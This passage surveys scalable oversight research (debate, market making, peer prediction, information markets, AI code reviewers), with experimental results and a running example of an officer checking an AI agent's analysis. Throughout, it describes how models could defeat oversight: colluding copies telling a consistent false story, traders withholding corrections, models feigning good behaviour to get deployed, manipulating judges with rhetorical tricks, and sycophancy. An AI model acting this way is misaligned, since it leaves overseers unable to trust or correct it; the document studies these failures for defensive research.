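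Rewards based on other people's answers can also favour flattery. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a peer-prediction method from 2004, an answer scores higher if it is more common than respondents predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts this to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. Suppose respondents predicted an even split between two answers, but 90% of honest answers would support the user's view. Always agreeing with the user scores $\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$, while honest reporting scores 0.37 on average. Honest reporting scores higher only on average over many questions. If every sampled answer is the same, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, even if the shared answer is false.

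### When a false story is coherent

Suppose the agent started by dropping the records of people who had moved away. Every later table would use the same incomplete records, so the shares would add up, and copies of the agent might well repeat the mistake. All the methods so far have this weakness, because they look for contradictions and a consistent false account contains none.

Using different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 2,485 pairs of models on one set of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. This rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question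 wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the same problem among model judges and proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges known to share errors, which requires identifying those errors first.

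Fluri and colleagues accept the objection for consistency checks. A contradiction proves that there is a mistake, but passing the checks doesn't prove that the answers are correct. Some researchers hope that lies are harder to keep consistent than the truth, in which case the checks might help against a deceptive agent. They don't help against an honest mistake in the data, because an agent will carry it through every table consistently.

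Cross-examination handles a false but coherent story better than a consistency check alone. Once a debater has committed to the story, the opponent can attack the story itself, for example by pointing to the missing movers. This requires an opponent who knows about them and a judge who can decide the final point.

Unsupervised elicitation depends on truth being the most prominent pattern in the examples. Canavan and colleagues added a small set of easy questions with known answers to steer the model towards truth, but this only partly solved the problem.

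Peer prediction assumes that the models don't coordinate and that each has some information about the question. Even when both assumptions hold, an answer can be informative without being true. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert had learned to expect it, their answers would predict one another as well as before. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) states a related limit, that the information two answers give about each other is only a lower bound on the information one of them gives about the task.

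For the officer, a second source of data may therefore be more useful than a second model. Tax records, for instance, might still show the jobs of people who left town, so the officer could check the agent's four-point figure against data unaffected by its mistake.

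## Market-based oversight

A bettor can make a sure profit from forecasts that contradict each other, but not from forecasts that are false but consistent. Prediction markets deal with this by waiting for the outcome and paying the traders who were right. The officer can't do that, because no event will reveal whether the bus-pass conclusion follows from the analysis. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a market that pays out according to what a person ends up believing.

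### Predicting where a person will end up

The scheme trains two models, a predictor and a trader. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the person will give to "yes" at the end. Its estimate in round $t$ is $p_t$.
2. The trader, which can query the predictor, writes whichever argument will move that estimate furthest, up or down.
3. The predictor reads the argument and estimates again. The two models repeat this until the estimates stop changing.
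4. The person reads all the arguments and gives her own probability, $p^*$.

The trader earns $|p_{t+1} - p_t|$ in each round. The predictor's loss is

$$-p^*\ln p_t - (1-p^*)\ln(1-p_t),$$

which is lowest when $p_t = p^*$.

Suppose the predictor's initial estimate for the bus-pass conclusion is 0.8. The trader's first argument, that dropping the movers distorted the comparison, lowers the estimate to 0.3. Its second, that some of the movers are still in the employment records, raises it to 0.35. No other argument changes it. The officer reads both arguments and also gives 0.35, so the predictor's loss is 1.12 for its first estimate and 0.65 for its last. Starting at 0.35 would have reduced its loss. After training, the developers discard the trader and keep the predictor, which should give the belief the officer would reach after hearing every relevant argument.

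Hubinger got the idea from markets in which a trader can influence the outcome. If "yes" costs $p$ and a trader can lower its probability to $q$, a bet on "no" has an expected profit of $(1-q)/(1-p) - 1$ per pound. At a price of 0.8, a trader with an argument that lowers the officer's belief to 0.3 would expect to make £2.50 for each pound bet. A stable price therefore suggests that no such argument is left.

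The trader must optimize only for its reward in the current round, a property called myopia. A trader that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces, or argue for a falsehood and earn a second reward by correcting it. Hubinger regards this requirement as an advantage because he thinks it is easier to check whether a model plans ahead at all than whether its plans extend beyond the current training episode. A model with such long-term plans might behave well in training only so that developers deploy it. He proposed checking for myopia with the predictor and with tools for inspecting model internals, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work.

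On the grid, the basic scheme has one human judge, who sees the same material as the models, and it doesn't split the question. The trader is closest to a free critic. It may argue for either side, but it earns nothing by agreeing with the current estimate. Letting the trader question saved copies of itself, as in cross-examination, would give the scheme an extra power.

In market making, the trader may use any argument for any answer, whereas debaters defend fixed answers. Hubinger therefore expects market making to account for every convincing position instead of just two. For open questions, the predictor assigns a probability to each answer the person might write.

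### Citing answers that nobody has checked

One commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making could settle fewer questions than debate. A debate can follow one disputed branch of a huge argument, but in market making the person has to work out the right answer from the arguments she sees. If each argument can add only two numbers, a debate about the sum of 1,000 numbers takes about 10 steps, while market making takes about 1,000. The commenter compared debate to the complexity class PSPACE and market making to the smaller class NP.

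Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's answers to other questions. The person would accept only two kinds of argument: that a list of one number sums to that number, and that a list sums to $x + y$ because the predictor gives $x$ for the first half and $y$ for the second.

Suppose the predictor correctly gives 8 and 9 as the sums of the two halves of the list 3, 5, 2, 7. If it says 20 for the whole list, the trader cites the 8 and the 9, the person changes the answer to 17, and the trader collects a reward. Only an answer of 17 leaves the trader no profit. The trader can also profit from wrong answers about single numbers, and can use correct answers for shorter lists to expose a wrong answer for a longer one. By induction, a predictor that leaves the trader no profit is correct for lists of any length, although the person never adds more than two numbers.

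*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extends the argument from sums to computer programs. To show what a program will output, the trader works out one step and cites the predictor's answer about the rest, and the person checks that step. This covers EXP, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. The contents of the computer's memory may be too long for the person to read, so a stronger version uses pointers, which let her refer to a text without reading it. With pointers, market making covers R, the class of all yes-or-no questions that some program is guaranteed to answer eventually.

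Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), uses the same argument to show that iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling also reach EXP. Amplification with pointers reaches R as well. Access to such large complexity classes therefore seems to come from letting a person rely on a model's unchecked answers, not from the market.

The proofs assume that the models are optimal and that the person can carry out any polynomial-time procedure. Under these assumptions, she is right to trust the cited answers. But the predictor is not yet optimal during training. The commenter warned that the trader could cite a nonsensical answer, the person would treat it as correct, and her feedback would teach the predictor another mistake. Errors also accumulate along a chain of cited answers, as in any scheme that needs every step to be right.

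Answers can also support each other in a circle. The predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8 would justify 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. Induction rules this out only if every claim rests on simpler ones. Hubinger thought a person could in theory always arrange this for questions a computer can answer. The commenter replied that people couldn't do so in practice. Another commenter hoped that correct answers would gradually spread from simple questions to hard ones if people found arguments from simpler cases more convincing. But he or she conceded that many questions have no obvious simpler case. One example is whether the late applicants resemble the pass holders.

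### Estimates that don't settle on the truth

The same discussion raised a more basic doubt, about whether the estimates settle at all. Suppose the question is how many of 1,000 tossed coins landed heads, and the person can look at one coin at a time. She counts the heads she has seen and adds half the number of unseen coins. If 700 coins are heads and the trader shows her ten random ones, seven of them heads, she answers

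$$7 + \frac{990}{2} = 502.$$

The predictor therefore learns to predict about 502. Each further coin moves her answer by half a coin, so the trader can keep earning. The trader would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true number from the start and never changed it, so the trader has an incentive to prevent this by varying what it reveals.

Hubinger replied that a trader that considers how its habits affect the predictor's training isn't myopic in his sense. The commenter asked how anyone would train a trader that doesn't do this. Debate has constant-sum rewards, and the commenter believed one could prove that training a debater against copies of itself reaches an equilibrium. Market making has no such proof, partly because the trader is supposed to ignore how it changes the situation it will face in the next round.

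Even a stable estimate may be wrong. An early argument might persuade the person to stop reading, so nothing later can change her mind. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this for centuries, so a predictor trained on questions that people settle quickly may have no sensible way to predict the final answer. Hubinger also conceded that a false argument might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the person has heard every reply. He thought market making would probably handle this better than debate, but he did not hold that view very strongly.

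### Experiments with language models

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that openly available language models could play the two roles. It was a small course project and did not include the training that the scheme depends on.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, also without training. One copy of a model answered a question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. Another copy wrote a one-sentence argument meant to move that probability as far as possible. The exchange continued until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the answering copy had given ten judgements. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the answering copy's first answer, in percentage points.

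| Models | Common misconceptions | Everyday dilemmas | General knowledge | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| 7 Qwen3 models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| 4 Llama 3 models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test, but results differed widely between models. The biggest Llama model gained 17 points on common misconceptions, while the other three gained 1 point on average. GPT-OSS-120B lost accuracy on four of the five tests.

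The gains might come simply from extra reasoning, since the baseline was a single answer. Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, but they give no figures for the individual tests.

This is a looser scheme than Hubinger's, in which a predictor forecasts a person's final belief and learns from its errors. Here, the model reports its own belief, with no person involved and no reward. The experiment shows that some models correct themselves when challenged, but it doesn't test whether a weaker judge could supervise a stronger agent, because both copies are equally capable and see the same material.

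Much of the same team later built a market with real trading. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B $100 each to bet on which of two answers was correct. A fixed formula set the prices. If traders have bought $q_1$ shares in one answer and $q_2$ in the other, the total they have paid, apart from a constant, is

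$$100\,\ln\!\left(e^{q_1/100} + e^{q_2/100}\right).$$

Raising a price from 0.5 to 0.6 then costs $22, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs $69, so it gets harder to push the market towards certainty.

In three sets of runs, markets of ten honest traders scored 67.6%, 68.0% and 70.4%, no better than the 70.2% that one copy scored alone. The copies tended to make the same mistakes. For $N$ traders whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

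$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.70$, ten traders are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more copies would not raise this above 1.43. Training on human or AI preferences seems to be one cause of the correlation, which rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this step in a family of models released at several stages of training. Mixing two model families raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters to about 2.3.

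Begin and colleagues also told some agents to work out the true answer and bet against it. The researchers compared the market with a form of debate without a separate judge, in which agents read each other's reasoning and then answer again.

| Honest and malicious agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

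Debate did better than the market until most of the agents were malicious. It may have lost its lead then because a misleading argument can persuade honest agents, while a bet only changes the price. With one honest agent against nine malicious ones, the market's accuracy rose to 75% when a program stopped the malicious agents from betting whenever the true answer's price was already above 0.65. The researchers describe this as self-deterrence, but the program made that choice for the agents, keeping them out of 44% of trades.

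The traders were also overconfident, reporting confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 regardless of how often they were right. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) proposes letting agents use earlier payouts to learn how much to bet. The harder problem for the officer is that Begin's market paid traders according to an answer key.

### Paying for corrections

A market price shows what traders believe but not why. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes paying traders to disclose their evidence too. But evidence is hard to price, because a buyer can't tell what information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to buy it. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), a language model inspects the information for the buyer and keeps only what it buys.

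The model can still misjudge information that needs context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a buyer who gives an event a probability of 0.1. A seller knows a fact that would raise her estimate to 0.4 and a correction that would then lower it to 0.2. In the officer's case, the event might be that an audit will confirm the four-point figure. The fact might be that late applicants had the same work history as pass holders, and the correction might be that this holds only for those who stayed in town.

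Suppose the buyer pays by the improvement in her log score, the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If the event happens, the seller earns $\ln(0.4/0.1) \approx 1.39$ for the fact alone and $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.69$ for the fact with its correction, so hiding the correction is more profitable.

The buyer usually has to pay before she knows what happens. If she believes the event has probability $r$, the expected gain from changing her forecast from $a$ to $b$ is

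$$r\ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

| What the seller reveals | Her forecast | Gain if the event happens | Expected gain, as she sees it then | Expected gain, knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| The fact and the correction | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Someone who knows only the fact would judge it about seven times as valuable as the full story. Anyone who knows both would see that the fact alone does more harm than good, because a forecast of 0.4 is worse than one of 0.1 when the right figure is 0.2.

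In recursive inspection, the buyer's model examines a fact before paying for it, then queries the market for information about whether the fact is worth buying. Another seller can therefore profit by offering a correction. The model can query the market again about whether to buy that correction, and so on down to a fixed depth. It then makes the deepest purchase decision first and works back up.

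The model must remember the information it buys for all later decisions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that boiling removes the toxins. If the model used the fact about boiling only to decide which other facts to buy, and then forgot it, the buyer would eat rice although boiled legumes are better for her. The two also prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with recursive inspection as with any other procedure that bases each decision only on information already bought.

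A related scheme, proposed for training AI agents, generalises Hubinger's. One copy of a model gives the person some information, another copy may add to it, and so on until no copy expects to gain by continuing. The person then uses everything she has learned to judge how much each contribution improved her decision, and rewards each copy accordingly. In the example, a copy that reveals only the fact gets −0.05, and a copy that adds the correction gets 0.09. A copy that reveals both at once gets 0.04, so it no longer gains by leaving the correction out. Hubinger's trader earns a reward for any change in the prediction, while these copies earn one only if the change still looks like an improvement at the end. The number of copies must have no fixed limit, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward.

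The researchers have built a server for recursive inspection but haven't tested either scheme as a way to supervise AI. Their mathematics also assumes that the person draws the right conclusion from whatever she has seen, so it doesn't cover arguments that exploit errors in her reasoning.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the training scheme is imperfect even under this assumption, because a true claim may be too expensive to defend. Suppose the bus-pass conclusion is correct, but another copy can cheaply cast doubt on it by mentioning the missing movers. If the only good reply is to trace all the movers through tax records, and this costs more than the reward for being right, no copy will offer the correct conclusion. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from such cases can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer.

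## Which combinations have been tried, and how far the results compare

Nobody has yet trained a predictor and a trader for market making as Hubinger proposed, and the closest experiments did not include a person. Researchers have studied debate through proofs, trials with people and training runs. The table places both among fourteen schemes on the grid. In the last column, "used in training" means the scheme's verdicts or scores supplied a model's reward or its training examples.

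| Scheme | Judge | Decomposition | Adversariality | Judge's access | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | Person or weaker model | None | One agent | Same material | Used in training |
| Iterated amplification | Person | Recursive | Cooperating | Less material | Used in training, on toy problems |
| Recursive reward modelling | Person | Recursive | Cooperating | Same material | Used in training, in a simplified form |
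| Debate | Person, panel or weaker model | None | Assigned opponents | Less or same | Used in training |
| Disagreement resolution | Weaker model | None | Cooperating | Same material | Tested without training |
| Answer and critic | Person or weaker model | None | Free critic | Same material | Used in training |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Fixed procedure | One step | Assigned opponents | Same material | Proved |
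| Prover-estimator debate | Fixed procedure | Recursive | Assigned opponents | Same material | Proved |
| Debate with cross-examination | Person | Recursive | Assigned opponents | Extra power | Proved |
| Sampling with rewinding | Fixed procedure | One step | One agent | Extra power | Proved, with a small test on digits |
| Prover-verifier game | Weaker model | None | One agent, sometimes told to mislead | Same material | Used in training |
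| Consistency checks | Agreement among answers | None | One agent | Extra power | Tested without training |
| Peer prediction | Agreement among answers | None | Several agents, each working alone | Same material | Used in training |
| Market making | Person | None | Free critic | Same material | Looser versions tested without training |

Researchers have used language models to test all eight schemes that leave the task whole, and have used five of the eight in training. Of the six schemes that split the task, four are supported mainly by proofs. Researchers have tried the other two only in simplified training runs, with iterated amplification on toy problems and recursive reward modelling on book summaries.

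Debate is the only scheme that has been tested with a panel of judges. Carro and colleagues ran those panels partly to test a theoretical argument that a diverse jury could stop dishonest debaters from exploiting a single judge's systematic errors. Iterated amplification is the only scheme whose design withholds material from the judge. Debate experiments have often withheld material too, but to make the judge weaker.

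All fourteen schemes judge answers or finished work. For agents that take a long series of actions, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead proposes a method that works while the agent is running.

### Why the scores don't form a ranking

Even debate has no single accuracy score, because experiments differ in the questions they use and in whose accuracy they measure. Human judges were right 88% of the time about stories hidden from them and 57.6% of the time about unfamiliar technologies. The 74.7% that Kenton and colleagues measured is the accuracy of the trained agent, not the judge.

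Results have differed even on the same set of reading questions. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, longer debates beat consultancy, but only when the debaters were human. The researchers had hired half of New York University's debate team for that experiment, as one of them says in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

Experiments also differ in how they create the gap between agents and judge. Some hid a story from the judge, and others gave the agents a calculator. Carro and colleagues chose a debater that outscores its model judges on standard benchmarks. Nobody knows how the gap created by hiding a story compares in size with a gap in benchmark scores.

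*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares debate and recursive reward modelling with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Results from mathematics favour scoring the steps when each has a verifiable answer, but open-ended work often lacks such answers. According to the paper, it is too early to rank the three methods for agents in production.

Scores also depend on how hard the debaters try to manipulate the judge. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: padding, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick with what they heard first. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

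The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of the time, whether or not it was accusing the right person. No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

Two features of the design probably made the effect larger. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation. The experiment shows that readers can be manipulated, but an opponent able to respond might undo some of the effect.

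### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

Most debate experiments use consultancy as their baseline, with the consultant randomly assigned an answer to defend. If debate beats this baseline, that shows judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only one side, which is wrong half the time. It doesn't show how debate compares with any other scheme in the table.

An unaided judge is also a weak baseline when the evidence is hidden from the judge, because a debate then provides information as well as arguments.

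Letting the consultant choose its answer causes the opposite problem, according to Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. On a sample of school arithmetic problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be more than 90% accurate, while a weak judge who checked the arguments might be less accurate. Scoring judges by accuracy rewards blind trust as long as the model is honest, even though the same judge would also believe the model if it started to lie.

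### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the agent's incentive to tell the truth instead. They run a scheme twice on each question, with the agent arguing once for the true answer and once for the false one. Let $p_{\text{true}}$ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that. The agent score difference is

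$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

Suppose the officer gives the agent's conclusion a probability of 0.8 when the agent is honest and 0.6 when it is lying. The difference in log probability is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29$. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

If the judge believes everything the agent says, she gives its answer probability 1 whether it is honest or lying, so the difference in log probability is 0, however accurate she is. If she ignores the agent and gives the true answer probability 0.8, a lying agent's answer gets only 0.2, and the difference is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.2 \approx 1.39$. A debate between two identical models that speak simultaneously is like this second case, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent. The measure is then equivalent to a measure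 of the judge's accuracy.

To estimate how an agent would respond to the incentive, the researchers assume that it usually picks the side that pays more. In one version of their formula, it argues for the truth with probability

$$\frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}.$$

That is 57% in the first example and 80% in the last.

The measure is better suited to training than to single decisions. The harsh critic described earlier gets a judge to accept only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Treating those rates as probabilities gives $\log 0.20 - \log 0.05 \approx 1.39$, the same as for the officer who ignores the agent. An agent could learn from either judge, but an officer who rejected four out of five correct analyses would get little use from the analyses.

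### The arithmetic benchmark

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school arithmetic problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. They compared debate and consultancy against an unaided judge and against a judge that reads one argument but can't ask questions, much as in ordinary training on human feedback. GPT-4o-mini was always the judge and never had a calculator. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

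A log score becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero, so the researchers used Brier scores, which put the difference on a scale from −2 to 2. Four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The unaided judge scored 1.24, a single argument 1.23, and four versions of consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37.

Debate came first by a small margin. When the scores are converted back to probabilities, the judge gave the true answer an average of about 81% alone and 86% after the best version of debate. Consultancy did far worse than leaving the judge alone. The researchers suspect that the questioning caused this, since a single argument without questions did almost no harm. The officer's instinct to cross-question the agent might therefore make her easier to mislead, at least if she reasons like GPT-4o-mini.

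More persuasive agents produced a larger difference under debate, but not under consultancy. Extra turns had no significant effect, perhaps because the problems were too simple to need them.

The benchmark can compare schemes only if someone runs them with the same questions, agents and judge, and so far two schemes from the table have been run this way. It also requires questions with known answers, and it reports averages, which can hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst cases as well, because a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for a model to steal a copy of itself.

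Another weakness is that the agents were honest or dishonest because they were instructed to be. An agent that learns to deceive in training may behave differently. Kenton and colleagues found that training can override such instructions. When they prompted their agent to misbehave and then trained it, its accuracy still rose with or without a critic, though it rose more with one.

### When checking makes people more confident in errors

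Recchia and colleagues studied how people cope with open consultancy, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. They were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% after, but they would have done better by always adopting the model's first answer.

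Half of the participants first read an argument for each option. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but they also followed the model less in general. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. Offering people a bonus for good questioning made no difference either.

People had much more time in the second experiment. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and gave a final probability. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

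People with the research questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, so again neither group did better than by simply deferring. The research raised people's confidence in both GPT-4's right and wrong answers, but more in the right ones, so it helped them a little to tell the two apart.

The participants' explanations suggest that this happened because many found nothing that contradicted the model and took that as support. Experts looked at the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The officer runs the same risk if she asks the agent which parts of its analysis to check.

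The team also re-examined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which people using a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't talk to the model, and conversations that ended in a wrong answer were longer on average. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers on the rest.

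That strategy can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on both groups. Together they score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.75 = 80\%$, five points more than the model alone, although the person hasn't checked any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the gain is only 0.2 points.

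Recchia and colleagues tested simple aids, not full debates, and they say little can be learned from their results about scalable oversight in general. But they knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any scheme had beaten open consultancy. Two later studies with human judges don't change that, because Carro and colleagues assigned their consultants an answer, and Liu and colleagues compared debates only with other debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics beat open consultancy in three of the five original pairings, but the judges were models.

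Open consultancy could also be harder to beat than these experiments suggest. The term originally described a consultant trained to convince its judge, and none of these consultants had that training.

### Use in production

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) states in passing that there is no documented case of production use at a frontier lab, but at least one system is nearly a counterexample.

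*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every proposed code change at OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. In a talk, Trębacz presents it as scalable oversight in practice. It fits the "answer and critic" row of the table, since a model comments on the code and an engineer decides what to do. The reviewer can also search the whole codebase and run the code. OpenAI's earlier critic, CriticGPT, influenced the design but was not suitable for deployment.

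Production changed what the critic is for. Engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, so the team accepted that the reviewer would miss some real bugs. It should make a comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0.$$

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The reviewer should then comment only if it is more than 37.5% sure. That threshold makes sense for everyday bugs, but an overseer worried about sabotage would want to hear about much weaker suspicions. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses separate checks tuned to catch as many errors as possible.

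The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote alone. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code. But the reviewer and the coding agent share an underlying model, and an error that both miss would not appear in either figure. The team also reports, without giving numbers, that fewer accepted changes need bug fixes later. It warns that engineers may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee, much as Recchia's participants did when their searches found nothing.

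So the October statement holds for debate and the other more elaborate schemes, as far as public documents show, but a plain critic has been in daily use since 2025. A newer disclosure, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 2026, summarises the company's safeguards as model alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring. "Model alignment" could cover many training methods, so the disclosure doesn't show whether labs use any scheme to train their models.

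Less formal arrangements are also spreading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read the first one's output. The second copy acts as the judge if no person reads that output.

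## Which choices rule each other out

A combination may be missing from the table because nobody has thought of it or because it can't work. Zwicky's method separates these cases by examining pairs of options, and the grid has 83 pairs. Only a few contain options that contradict each other outright. Other conflicts follow from a proof, from the agents' incentives or from the effort checking requires, and most of these can be worked around.

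### Conflicts by definition

An agent that must defend its answer can't also be free to concede, so the grid lists assigned opponents and cooperating agents as alternatives within one choice. Requiring agents to defend their answers also means the judge must always pick a side, because every debate ends in disagreement under the definition in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. A scheme can combine cooperation and assigned sides only in sequence, for example by letting the agents confer and then assigning sides on whatever they still dispute.

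A fixed procedure can't be combined with leaving the task whole, because it relies on a person's answers about a few parts of the task. If the bus-pass analysis stays whole, the officer can only say whether the whole analysis is right, which makes her the judge again. This rules out 4 × 3 = 12 combinations.

Assigned opponents can fit a scheme that relies only on agreement among answers, because an opponent can earn its reward by exposing contradictions. The bettor in Andrews and Sarkar's test does this, and simple arithmetic determines its winnings. A debater who wins by persuasion needs someone to persuade, so that kind of opponent seems not to fit. If every opponent worked that way, that would rule out another 3 × 3 = 9 combinations.

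Removing every combination that contains either conflict still leaves 159 of the 180. This 12% reduction is far smaller than is typical for Ritchey's much larger grids.

### Conflicts by theorem

Some design choices conflict only when three are combined. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that an efficient judge can't check a single untrusted agent on every computation that consults a black box, such as a person's judgement. Any two of these conditions (an efficient judge, a single agent and a black box) are compatible. For example, Shamir showed that an efficient judge can check a single agent if a program does all the judging. A judge with unlimited time can consult the person at every step and doesn't need the agent's help.

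Either adding an opponent or allowing only robust computations removes the conflict. A computation is robust if its result holds even when a small share of the answers are wrong. Rewinding the agent is not enough by itself, because the scheme by Guan and colleagues also needs a robust computation.

Recursive decomposition reintroduces a similar conflict, even with an opponent. Li and colleagues proved that if every step of an argument is sensitive to a few wrong answers, the number of human judgements that someone must make or predict grows exponentially with depth. Both theorems treat human judgement as a black box, so knowing more about how a person judges might weaken them.

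### Conflicts by incentive

Cooperation doesn't protect the officer if the experts are dishonest, because one expert can talk the other into a false answer. Replacing her with a statistician as judge would hardly help, because the judge has little to decide when the experts agree. Even honest experts can fall into agreement traps, and the Chicago team calls for safeguards against errors the experts make together. One safeguard would be a critic that gets no reward when the experts agree.

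Agreement among copies of a model proves little if they can coordinate. An overseer can prevent them from exchanging messages by questioning each copy in a separate session. But copies share their training, so each may work out what the others will answer. A dishonest model could then tell the same false story in every session. The value of outside evidence, such as tax records, doesn't depend on whether the copies can coordinate.

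Letting a weak judge question a lone persuader can also backfire, as it apparently did with the small model that judged the arithmetic benchmark of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues. The Chicago team did not let the judge ask questions in its experiments, so it is unclear whether two cooperating experts would also mislead a judge who questions them. The officer could reduce the risk by choosing her checks before the conversation starts, as Zhang and colleagues propose, or by having an opponent answer the agent. An opponent is a safer remedy for her than for a model judge, because Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people more reliably than it corrected weaker models.

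### What honest debaters can give away

The proofs about debate concern whether the verdict is right, and they leave the agents free to choose among many true things to say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that an agent can use this freedom to reveal information the question didn't call for and still win. For example, an agent that has to show a bridge is unsafe can use evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

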